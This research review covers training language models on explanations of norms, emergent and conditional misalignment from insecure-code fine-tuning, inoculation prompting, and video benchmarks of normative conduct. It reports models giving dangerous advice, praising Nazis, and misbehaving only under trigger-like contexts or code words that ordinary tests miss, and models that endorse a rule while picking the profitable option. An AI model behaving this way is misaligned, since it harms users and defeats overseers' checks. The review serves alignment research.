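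A team at Google DeepMind adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Their June 2026 research update, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that fine-tuning on conversations improved the model's scores on all four tests of conduct in unfamiliar situations. Fine-tuning on documents improved most of the scores, often adding to the gains from conversations. But the team spent weeks getting no positive results from documents, and some attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities.

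Good examples can teach a model the wrong norm. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on conversations in which it did so. The model then asked for clarification even when someone asked "What is 1+1?". Every example contained an unclear request, so nothing in them showed that the lack of clarity mattered. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with problems of this kind, because a clear question followed by a direct answer shows when the norm doesn't apply. The team suspects that explaining when a trait should give way to something else also helps, but they did not test this separately.

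### Documents against contrary examples

Real training data may contain examples that conflict with the stated reasons. Baines and colleagues tested the effect of such conflicts in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Under a set of rules called the Charter, the clerk must choose the qualified crew that has received the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. A clerk interested only in profit would choose the cheapest crew.

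Researchers trained some models on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, and others on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit favored the same crew. In later tests where the Charter and profit favored different crews, the first group followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

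The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk's choice contradicted the documents. The rate of following the Charter fell from 90% to 13%, and in the opposite experiment the rate of maximizing profit fell from 92% to 46%. A small number of contrary examples can therefore undo much of the effect of far more text.

The contrary examples could have this effect because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well and so gave no evidence for either. Suppose a learner starts a million times as confident that the clerk follows the Charter as that he maximizes profit. Suppose also that when the two conflict, a Charter clerk makes the profitable choice by mistake one time in ten, while a profit clerk makes it nine times in ten. Each contrary example then favors profit by 9 to 1. Since 9⁷ is about 4.8 million, seven contrary examples are enough to reverse the learner's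 opinion. A language model doesn't calculate odds this way, but the calculation shows why a reason learned beforehand may not withstand demonstrations that consistently contradict it.

Contrary examples also weakened the method in the email scenarios. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good responses with bad ones and retrained Qwen2.5. When 2% of the responses were bad, misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had trained on the explanatory documents. It was 65% in the model that had not trained on them. When 20% were bad, the documents no longer kept misconduct below its original level.

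Baines and colleagues also tested rules that models had read about but never seen in their fine-tuning examples, which covered five of the Charter's seven clauses. On the other two clauses, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in one large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a separate experiment with a made-up programming language, after fine-tuning on some rules, models generally followed the rules they had only read about less often than before.

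These results are evidence that describing conduct is not enough, but they are weaker evidence about whether explaining it would be. The Charter is a list of rules with no stated reasons, and a sample instruction for writing its documents gives the clerk's objective as applying the Charter exactly. A model taught that the rules were meant to share work fairly might have inferred the two missing clauses, but the experiment didn't test this. Baines and colleagues add that their methods may be less effective than those the large companies use.

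OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports negative results with another kind of document. The company trained one model on 340 million tokens about fictional AIs that behaved well, including their reasons for not behaving badly, and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two models differed little on realistic tests of conduct. On some tests, the model trained on documents about bad behavior did better.

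OpenAI suggests that documents of both kinds may have made misconduct more salient to the models, which could have helped them learn better conduct later. Something similar might explain part of the benefit in the other studies, since reading at length about an ethical problem could help regardless of the reasons given. But OpenAI's documents didn't explain a specification, and its experiment left out the safety training that would normally follow. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone helped much less than documents combined with demonstrations.

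### Whether stated reasons guide behavior

A model that gives a good reason for its choice may have chosen on some other basis. People do this too, but a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. In *Follow the Norm* (August 2026), Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues examined how models' justifications change with training. They took short rules about fairness and cheating from a collection based partly on Reddit discussions, and generated self-interested versions that broke the original norms. They then fine-tuned three models on either the original rules or the self-interested versions and gave them dilemmas about secrets and favoritism at work.

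Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the models' justifications by hand, 20 from each combination of model version and prompt, without knowing which model had produced each one. With no special instruction, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules or professional limits in 8 of 20 cases and moral principles in another 8. After training on the norm-breaking rules, it appealed to self-interest in 17 of 20. It also made self-interest sound respectable, for instance by describing hiding information as setting a clear boundary.

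An instruction at the start of the conversation could reverse the pattern. The norm-breaking model appealed to moral principles in all 20 justifications when instructed to be honest and fair, and the original model appealed to self-interest in 17 of 20 when instructed to be the opposite. The other two models changed in broadly the same ways, though the norm-breaking training had less effect on Qwen, and Pixtral often gave incoherent answers.

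Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may produce its justification after the fact. Their experiment can't settle whether this happens. The norm-breaking data contained both self-interested rules and matching actions, so training could have changed the models' justifications and actions separately. The experiment does show that a consistent, well-phrased reason is poor evidence that a model has learned the right norm.

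This matters more for explaining the results of *Teaching Claude Why* than for the results themselves. Kutasov and colleagues measured what the model did in the scenarios, so a fall from 22% to 3% is an improvement in conduct whatever the model's stated reasons were. But it doesn't show that the model now refuses for those reasons. Training on ethical reasoning may have made the model more inclined to act like a conscientious character in general. Similarly, training on [insecure code](#) seems to affect models differently when the code has an innocent purpose.

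Another objection, from Baum, Binkytė and colleagues' *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), is that reward can represent a norm only as a penalty for breaking it. They argue that a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, whereas a norm is supposed to exclude that gain as a reason. They exempt supervised fine-tuning from this objection, including training on documents that explain norms, because it doesn't penalize violations. But they think its examples also leave open what a model does when nobody would notice.

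The models in the Charter experiments could often describe the norm without following it. Models trained with 2% contrary examples still described and endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as those trained with none, but they now usually chose the cheapest crew. Google DeepMind saw a related pattern in Gemini, which could list the intended traits before it reliably showed them. When Baines and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on one model, they could read its reasoning. It often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest one anyway.

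## Language models trained on one act under different stated justifications

Someone might write the same program with a hidden security hole to cheat a customer or to give students an exercise in secure coding. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) used such programs to test whether the reason given for an act affects what a language model learns from it. They kept the assistant's answers the same and changed only the users' requests.

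### The same code, with and without a class

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design and extends it. Each example in the "insecure" set pairs a coding request with an answer containing a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. The "educational" set has the same answers, but the users ask for insecure code and give a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like. The wording and purpose vary between examples. A control set pairs the original requests with secure code.

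Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what they would wish for. GPT-4o trained on the insecure set gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Models trained on this set praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although their training examples contained only code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and did not find it in models trained on the educational set or on secure code.

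Their explanation is that an assistant seems to mean harm when it slips a flaw into a stranger's program, so a model trained to imitate it may become more malicious in general. When a teacher asks for the same flaw, the request is enough to explain why the assistant writes it, without any bad intentions, so training on this example need not change the model's general character.

However, the educational requests changed two relevant facts at once. They supplied a good purpose, and they also meant that the user knew about the flaw and wanted it. A user who asked for insecure code without saying why would not be deceived either. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the educational purpose and how much from the request itself.

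### Explaining the unwanted behavior in advance

In October 2025, two groups turned this idea into a training method called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. If every training example includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answers in English without the instruction but still often uses capitals.

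Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. A simplified calculation shows why surprise might matter. Suppose a model can give only a secure or an insecure answer, and gives the insecure one with probability p. Training on an insecure answer then pushes the model toward such answers with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If the model would write flawed code for an unsuspecting user 2% of the time, the push is 0.98. If it would do so 90% of the time for a teacher who asked for it, the push is only 0.10, so the example changes the model much less.

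Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this account in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on four kinds of flawed data, including programs written only to pass a visible test and replies that always agreed with the user. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally did more to prevent it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Choosing instructions this way failed for one model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

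The meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error with a similar one saying only that users often ask for code. Only the instruction about errors prevented emergent misalignment. In another test, they trained a model on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice." The instruction kept the German from spreading to other characters only if the model had already learned that Alice speaks German.

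But the exact words matter too, sometimes in ways that their meaning doesn't easily explain. To keep a model from learning to agree with users who are wrong, Wichers and colleagues used the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct". It became much less effective when they changed "Behave" to "Respond". Tan and colleagues found that training on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favorite animal from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to hate owls prevented the increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. They suspect that the lists had made the word "owl" itself more prominent for the model.

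An inoculation prompt can work without justifying the behavior. One of the most effective, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. It explains why an assistant would write a security flaw but doesn't make writing one acceptable. The experiments therefore support the claim that an explanation limits what a model learns from an act, but they don't show that a good reason does this better than a bad one.

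### When the reason becomes a trigger

The educational models had passed tests whose prompts did not mention a class. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues asked the same general questions inside a prompt that resembled the training requests, with a remark about preparing materials for a class at the start and a note that the answer was for legitimate purposes at the end. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, and far more often on some questions. One model, for example, answered a question about women and men by saying that women belong in the kitchen.

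| Model and training examples | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code without a reason | 20% misaligned | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code for a class | No broad misalignment | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near zero | Near zero |

The 65% figure comes from prompts that resembled coding tasks, and the rows below it come from the classroom prompt. The GPT-4.1 result is an average over seven training runs. The secure-code control makes it unlikely that the classroom prompt alone caused the bad answers. The note in that prompt also stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors, the opposite of what the training requests had asked for, so a model that relied on the meaning of the request would not be expected to misbehave. The same prompt had little effect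 on GPT-4o, so the effect depends on the model.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They suggest that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behavior either everywhere or in contexts like those of the examples. A stated reason reduces the general change but may leave the context-specific one, which ordinary tests can easily miss. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 mentions a class, and 7.1% of the answers in those conversations are misaligned. Then 800 answers from ordinary conversations would include, on average, about 0.06 misaligned answers from this cause.

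A context can become a trigger for a behavior even if it gives no reason for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. Fish give no reason to poison a recipe, but the model had learned to associate them with harm, and it may have learned to associate classes with harm in the same way.

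### Answers the model wrote itself

In the code experiments, the model being trained did not write the training answers. If a model instead trains on answers it writes when given an instruction, that instruction should explain the answers more completely. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with trivia questions. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia but to be truthful and helpful on everything else, then trained it on its wrong answers together with the instruction.

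When they later repeated the instruction and asked general questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for a copy trained on wrong answers from another model, Qwen3-32B. The 11.6% is still striking because the original instruction limited the lying to trivia, and the general questions were not trivia. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under two similar instructions, one of which asked for right answers to trivia. In another comparison, using a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

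Written reasoning reduced misalignment further. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the original instruction. This fell to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning about why the assistant was giving a wrong answer, for instance because the user wanted one. Dubiński and colleagues interpret this reasoning as a further explanation of the act. But when they deleted the reasoning and trained the model on only the final answers, the rate was 6.3%, so about four-fifths of the improvement occurred without training on any written reasons.

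All these experiments used small amounts of fine-tuning, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are no longer recent models. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, but they did not test full reinforcement learning themselves. They think inoculation prompting may still be worth using if developers know about the triggers.

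### Words and their meaning

A prompt that contradicts the training instruction can show whether a model follows the instruction's meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When they later told the models never to adopt unexpected characters, many still gave their name as Hitler. The results varied widely between training runs. With a different training instruction, the models gave that name only when the prompt was very close to the instruction.

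In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a code word to avoid the accidental associations of ordinary words. They taught a model its meaning by training it on documents, as in the studies of teaching reasons through documents. The documents described AI systems that behaved well except in a mode named by the code word, in which they gave unsafe advice so that researchers could study it. The team then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt placing it in that mode.

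Outside the mode, the model gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents. But the rate rose to 51% with a prompt that described the model as being in "quarantine mode", without the code word. It rose to 43% with "simulation mode" and 38% with "sandbox mode". These results alone don't show that the model ignored meaning, since a simulation is somewhat like the mode in the documents, and a person might also assume that the same permission applied.

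Negation is a clearer test. In a reinforcement learning version of the experiment, published in September 2026, O'Brien and colleagues told the models that they were *not* in the special mode. One training run produced a model that still misbehaved on both tests. The model from another run still gave risky advice but misbehaved less on general questions, and the model from a third misbehaved less on both. None avoided misbehavior entirely. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the boundary depended more on whether the code word was present than on what the sentence meant. Three runs with three different outcomes are weak evidence for a general rule, though they fit the results from GPT-4.1.

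The content of the documents still had an effect. Documents about unsafe behavior lowered the rate of bad advice by about 32 percentage points and the rate of misconduct on other tests by about 20. Documents that linked the code word to harmless behavior, such as relating every question to baking, lowered bad advice by about 9 points and misconduct by about 13. Much of the benefit on the other tests may therefore have come from having a special context at all, whatever purpose the documents gave it.

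### How to tell a reason from a cue

A model can treat a stated reason as a surface cue, associating its wording with a behavior without using its meaning. In the educational examples, the teacher's purpose and vocabulary are confounded. To separate them, an experimenter would need requests that vary each while holding the other constant.

For example, one could train three copies of a model on the same insecure programs. The first copy would see a classroom request, the second an irrelevant remark of the same length, and the third only a password. All three would also train on ordinary requests answered with secure code. The table shows how the copy trained on classroom requests should behave in the test, depending on what it learned.

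| New request | If it learned the reason | If it learned the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "I need vulnerable code for my class" | Writes the flaw | Writes the flaw |
| "My trainees practice by hunting for holes, so leave one in" | Writes the flaw | Writes secure code |
| "My class is over, and this goes on the hospital's server tonight" | Writes secure code | Writes the flaw |
| A coding request with no purpose | Writes secure code | Writes secure code |

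None of these requests should affect what the model says about women and men. The model may already understand what a class is for, so the experimenters would also have to test it before fine-tuning to measure how training changes its answers. If the irrelevant remark or the password limited the spread of bad behavior as well as the classroom request did, the content of the reason would explain little of the effect.

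Existing results suggest why the ordinary requests are needed. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction still wrote insecure code without it. Models trained on the educational set wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without a reason. The explanations kept the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects but seem to have done little to limit the insecure code itself. No training example showed a request that called for secure code, so this failure may reflect the choice of examples as much as how the models learn.

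Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested a remedy of this kind. Only 5% of their examples showed the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training and paired them with varied prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt. In all six experiments, the unwanted behavior then appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it. Repeating the same examples without changing their prompts helped less on average, so the improvement did not come from repetition alone.

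But a sharp boundary doesn't prove that a model understands the reason for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models to show the unwanted behavior mainly when a prompt contained a particular password, and wrong passwords had much less effect. A password can't make harmful advice acceptable, yet it controlled the behavior better than many of the explanations did. Varied examples can teach a model to respond to the right words without teaching it how to handle situations the examples left out.

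### From code to social norms

The coding experiments are unusually close to the paired acts because they keep the act fixed while changing the surrounding facts. They show that stating those facts during training can greatly affect what a model does elsewhere. But they mainly measured whether the model became generally malicious, not whether it applied a norm about code correctly, so a model could give harmless answers to every question about quick money and dinner parties and still put a security hole in a hospital's software.

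With social norms, a stated reason is also harder to check. The classroom requests stated the deciding fact plainly, and the researchers treated it as true. In ordinary life, someone may falsely claim to own a bicycle or to have a patient's consent, and the person whose consent matters may be absent from the conversation. A model that had learned the reason would need to notice when such a claim was doubtful, which none of these experiments tested.

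Learning to respond only to wording could be especially harmful for norms about consent, because permission and refusal often use the same words. "She agreed to the operation" and "she never agreed to the operation" differ by one word. A hospital assistant that had learned to treat any mention of agreement as permission could read the second sentence and schedule the surgery.

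## How well models judge conduct from video

The coding experiments gave the deciding facts in writing. A household robot mostly has to find them itself from what its camera shows. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, for models that take in images as well as text. The model has to judge conduct in some and choose what to do next in others.

A model can misjudge a scene for several reasons. Suppose a video shows a party guest taking a beer from the fridge, and the model has to judge whether she is allowed to. If the model misses a visible label on the bottle that reads "Sam's, please leave", it makes a perception error. If the bottle is Sam's but has no label, the model has a fact gap, because the video doesn't show whose it is. If the model has been told that Sam offered her the beer but still judges the act wrong because the bottle is his, it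 has a reason gap, because it hasn't learned that his consent makes taking the beer acceptable. Better perception would correct only the perception error. Benchmarks usually record only that an answer was wrong, so it takes some work to identify the cause.

### Choosing the best action from a list

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 video clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday activities filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. For each question, the model picks the most appropriate next action from five options, including "none", and then the best justification from another five. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The right answer is to get to dry ground first.

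The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. This gap dates from 2025 and doesn't measure what current models can do, because developers have since released newer ones.

Models needed the video to answer the questions. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.1%, slightly less than it would have scored by always choosing the same option. Written descriptions of the scenes helped some models much more than others. They raised the score of o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, from 15.0% to 41.5%, but raised GPT-4o's score only from 17.7% to 21.0%. GPT-4o scored 39.8% with the video itself.

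To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning for 100 tasks. They attribute more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. This is good evidence that better perception alone would not have prevented most of the errors. But their categories were unsuitable norms, wrong priorities between norms, misperception and refusal to answer, with none for missing information. If a model mistook two strangers for friends because the clip didn't show their relationship, the error would have been counted under one of these four.

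Similar cases also helped. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when the researchers gave it the five most relevant cases from elsewhere in the benchmark, but only to 41.3% when they gave it random ones. This supports the view that well-chosen examples can guide a model in a new situation. However, the benchmark's cases come with justifications, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of examples from the effect of reasons.

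### Giving reasons instead of choosing them

Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can think of a good action itself, and the answer key may be wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, asked researchers to review the official answers to some of these questions, and the reviewers often disagreed. In one clip, the person wearing the camera is mowing a lawn, and the official answer was to rake up the clippings. The reviewers thought the next step was to keep mowing the current strip. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable answers.

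The new benchmark has 1,420 clips from the same source. Human annotators worked through 190 of them, and GPT-5.4 produced the annotations for the other 1,230. Each annotation lists visible facts, the reasons those facts provide, and several actions that the reasons support. Most of the tests ask a model to produce a similar list from the video frames alone. Its answer receives three scores between 0 and 1: A for how well its actions match the annotators' actions, F for how well its facts match theirs, and S for whether it connects each action to the right facts and reasons. The overall score for a clip is

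R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

Multiplying the scores prevents a model from making up for a complete failure on one by doing well on the others. The table gives average results on the 190 clips for three of the twelve systems when the prompt explicitly asked for facts, reasons and actions.

| Model | Actions (A) | Facts (F) | Support (S) | Overall (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.368 | 0.423 | 0.379 | 0.385 |
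| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.327 | 0.433 | 0.342 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.283 | 0.403 | 0.368 | 0.340 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of the twelve models. The models did best at listing facts and often worst at listing the actions that the annotators considered reasonable. Li and colleagues report that models often found a plausible action but failed to connect it to the right reasons. In a badminton clip, for example, the camera wearer holds out the shuttlecock to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL 8B proposed serving it over the net and gave general reasons about keeping a rally going, without mentioning the handover.

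Action scores are low partly because of how they were measured. An auditor examined 216 proposed actions that had matched the annotations poorly and found that some were reasonable actions the annotators hadn't listed or had worded differently. Correcting for this raised the average action score on the audited clips from 0.319 to 0.360, above the support score of 0.338, so finding the right support was the hardest part in this sample. The audit covered only a small share of the models' answers, so it is weaker evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

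A score of 0.385 also doesn't mean that the model was right 38.5% of the time, because a sensible answer can score badly. Three people each proposed one action for the same 30 clips, and their actions matched the annotations with an average score of only 0.257. Models asked for a single action scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on all 190 clips. This doesn't show that the models have better judgment, because the people saw the clips in a different form and some didn't know the activities, for example taking a huddle in a climbing gym for a group ritual or a game.

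The overall score also only weakly tests whether a model has the right reasons. When Li and colleagues kept the annotators' actions and facts but replaced their reasons with reasons from another clip, the support score fell from nearly 1 to 0.577, but the overall score only fell to 0.830. Answers with vague reasons such as "This is safer" still scored 0.804 overall. A model could therefore get most of the credit for the right action without the right reason, so the support score is more informative than the overall ranking.

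Two annotators worked through 20 clips separately. Their agreement was 0.91 on reasons but only 0.61 on the final choice of action, so annotators could share reasons and still reach different verdicts.

### Acting on a norm that nobody mentions

A model may judge conduct well when asked about it but ignore the relevant norm while working on another task. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 550 simulated scenes, with 50 versions of each of eleven tasks. The model receives a first-person image, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, and writes a plan. It can reach every goal with or without breaking a norm.

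In one task, the model visits a friend who asks for help finding his ball. The ball is in someone else's bedroom, and the door is open. The model can walk in and take the ball, which breaks the norm, or tell the friend where it is. Other tasks involve joining a queue, crossing a road, putting back a mop and offering a seat to a grandparent.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted all 550 scenes with three kinds of instruction. One gave only the goal, another added a general reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and the third stated the specific rule.

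| Instruction | Reached the goal and followed the norm | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Goal and general reminder | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| Goal and specific rule | 50.6% | 63.8% |

When given only the goal, the models reached it while breaking the norm in 779 of 1,650 attempts (47%). In the bedroom task, they entered the bedroom or took the ball in almost every attempt and followed the norm only 0.7% of the time. When told the rule about bedrooms, they followed it 71.3% of the time, so they could evidently obey the norm but rarely did so without being told.

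Stating the rule helped more in some situations than in others. At the road crossing, compliance rose only from 37.3% to 38.7%, which suggests that the models had trouble finding or using the crosswalk. Some models also followed the norm by giving up on the goal. About a third of the attempts that respected the stated bedroom rule failed to help the friend find his ball.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of help. The first was a short description of the relevant parts of the scene, written by a person. The second was a set of five general norms that a search program had picked from a collection of more than 150,000. The third was a suggested norm that a small model had generated from the image.

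| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| General reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Note from the small model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description was supposed to contain only facts, but it improved compliance almost as much as the rule did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has more trouble noticing the relevant evidence than knowing general norms. If so, stating facts can sometimes improve compliance nearly as much as stating the rule, at least for norms the model already knows.

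However, whoever wrote the descriptions had already picked out a few details they considered important from everything in the image. The description for the bedroom task states that the ball is in someone else's room and adds that the model should consider whether to enter. The one for the dishes task states that the food will dirty the tableware and that there is a sink nearby. A model could therefore benefit from a description because it had missed something visible, lacked a fact, or hadn't known which facts were relevant. A description that also included ten unimportant details would better test whether the model could pick out the relevant ones.

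The poor result for general norms is also hard to interpret, because nobody checked whether the search program had found relevant ones. A norm about library fines, for example, would not help a model judge conduct at a crosswalk. The experiment shows that this way of looking up norms didn't work, but general knowledge of norms might still help.

The small model's notes are weak evidence that a model can learn to extend norms. The model trained on 1,100 artificial images, 100 for each of the same eleven tasks, with descriptions that stated the norm. The test scenes looked different but involved no new norms. When the model received the goal without the image, its notes still raised Gemini's compliance to 36.7%, from 21.6% without notes, so some of its help came from recognizing the kind of task.

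Another program sorted the failures by cause. It labeled 47.3% of all attempts as failures to recognize the norm when the instruction gave only the goal, and 12.5% when the instruction stated the rule. Failures labeled as conflicts between the norm and the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A human reviewer who could see the program's labels agreed with 97 of the 120 checked, so the general trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Here too, the program had no label for a fact missing from the scene.

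None of the instructions isolates the effect of explaining a norm. Some of the specific rules also state a purpose, such as respecting privacy or saving water, but others, such as the one about using the crosswalk, do not.

### Which norms get into the tests

A benchmark needs cases with answers that other people can check, which favors norms that are visible on camera. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an example. It uses 15-second clips from eight American and Chinese television shows. For each clip, Gemini 2.0 Pro generated a norm that the characters followed or broke, and three people who had grown up in the show's culture then corrected the output.

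The norm had to be one the characters displayed in the clip, so a norm whose relevance depended on an earlier episode was unlikely to be proposed. Most categories concern things people do by speaking, such as thanking, apologizing, greeting and criticizing. The tested models also received a transcript, so they depended even less on the picture.

The researchers then kept only the items on which people largely agreed, which reduced the set from 1,011 to 542. All three annotators had agreed on 54.0% of the American items but only 14.2% of the Chinese ones. Removing disputed items makes the answers more reliable, but it may also remove cases where the clip left out something important. Two viewers may disagree about a kiss only because one assumes that the characters are married and the other assumes that they have just met. Viewers who know the show may agree because they remember facts that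 the clip doesn't contain.

EgoNormia had a similar filter. Two reviewers had to agree on the best action, and the researchers discarded 58.3% of the original cases. The human score of 92.4% therefore comes from clips that people could agree on, and would probably be lower on a random sample. The table compares how the four benchmarks select their cases and how they treat the deciding facts that a camera tends to miss.

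| Benchmark | What a case needed | Treatment of consent, ownership, role and promises |
|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia | Two reviewers who agreed after watching the clip | Its privacy category includes possessions, and changes of role help to produce wrong options |
| NoRA | Facts, reasons and actions based on visible evidence | Annotators could note missing facts, but models earned no points for finding them |
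| NormAct | Relevant evidence visible in the scene | Two tasks involve a guest and other people's rooms or belongings |
| VideoNorms | A norm displayed in the clip, and broad agreement | Its categories include granting and rejecting requests |

None of the four has a category for promises. VideoNorms comes closest to covering consent, but its categories are about how people speak to each other. An item about a refused request would typically be about whether the refusal was appropriate, not what the other person may do afterward.

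NormAct does include ownership, but the instructions state that the model is a guest in a friend's house, which it could not have told from the picture. The scoring also doesn't account for permission. In the task about belongings, the model is thirsty and should ask the friend for a drink, and any plan in which it picks something up counts as a violation. A model that asked, heard "help yourself" and took a drink would fail. The benchmark can show that a model leaves other people's things alone, but not that it understands how consent changes what it may do.

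These choices limit what the low scores can show about learning from footage. The four benchmarks were mostly designed to keep the relevant evidence in view, unlike film of a bicycle rack, which can't show who owns which bicycle. The models' mistakes are therefore better evidence of perception errors and reason gaps than of fact gaps. A model could also score perfectly on all four and still be unable to tell whether the person taking a bicycle owns it.

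### One clip with two sets of facts

An experimenter could isolate the effect of a missing fact by showing a model the same clip twice and changing only the background information. For example, the clip might show a woman wheeling a bicycle out of a shared storage room. The experimenter could tell the model in writing, the first time, that she bought the bicycle last year and, the second time, that it belongs to a neighbor who told her not to use it. The right answer to the same question would then differ between the two showings.

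Such a test should count pairs of answers as well as single ones, because the number of pairs a model gets right shows how often the background fact changed its answer in the right direction. Suppose there are 200 clips, each with one permitted and one forbidden version. A model that ignores the text will give both versions the same answer, so it will get exactly 200 of the 400 questions right and none of the pairs. A model that gets 280 questions right, or 70%, might have got both answers right in as few as 80 pairs or as many as 140.

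The other causes of error need separate versions of each clip.

| What the model receives | What it has to do | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The clip and a question about what is visible | Describe the scene correctly | Perception error |
| The clip alone | Recognize that the clip doesn't settle whether the act is permitted, and ask | Overlooking a fact gap |
| The clip and the deciding fact | Change its verdict when the fact changes | Reason gap |
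| The clip and the deciding fact among ten irrelevant ones | Find the fact that matters | Reason gap |

If a model fails with the clip alone but succeeds once it is given the deciding fact, it probably lacked information. If it succeeds only when that fact is given without irrelevant ones, the experimenter has helped it by selecting the fact that matters. Some of the irrelevant facts should sound important, such as that the woman is in a hurry or that the bicycle is expensive. Otherwise, the model could find the deciding fact just by looking for words like "belongs".

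None of the four benchmarks includes this test, but EgoNormia contains much of the material for it. To write the wrong options, Rezaei and colleagues had a language model change the background of each scene, including people's roles and intentions, and then propose an action that would be right in the new situation. In the sample instruction, someone walking a dog beside a road should lead it on a leash. If the dog is a stray and the person is a trainer, the person should lure it to a shelter with a treat. The tested models were given the clip and the resulting options, but not the changed backgrounds.

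An experimenter could add those backgrounds to the questions and check whether the models' choices changed accordingly. However, some of the backgrounds would contradict the clip. In another version of the dog example, the owner is blind and the animal is a guide dog in a crowded city, which a viewer could see was false. The missing facts that NoRA's annotators wrote down may be more suitable, because the annotators chose them while watching the clips and thought these facts could change the decision.
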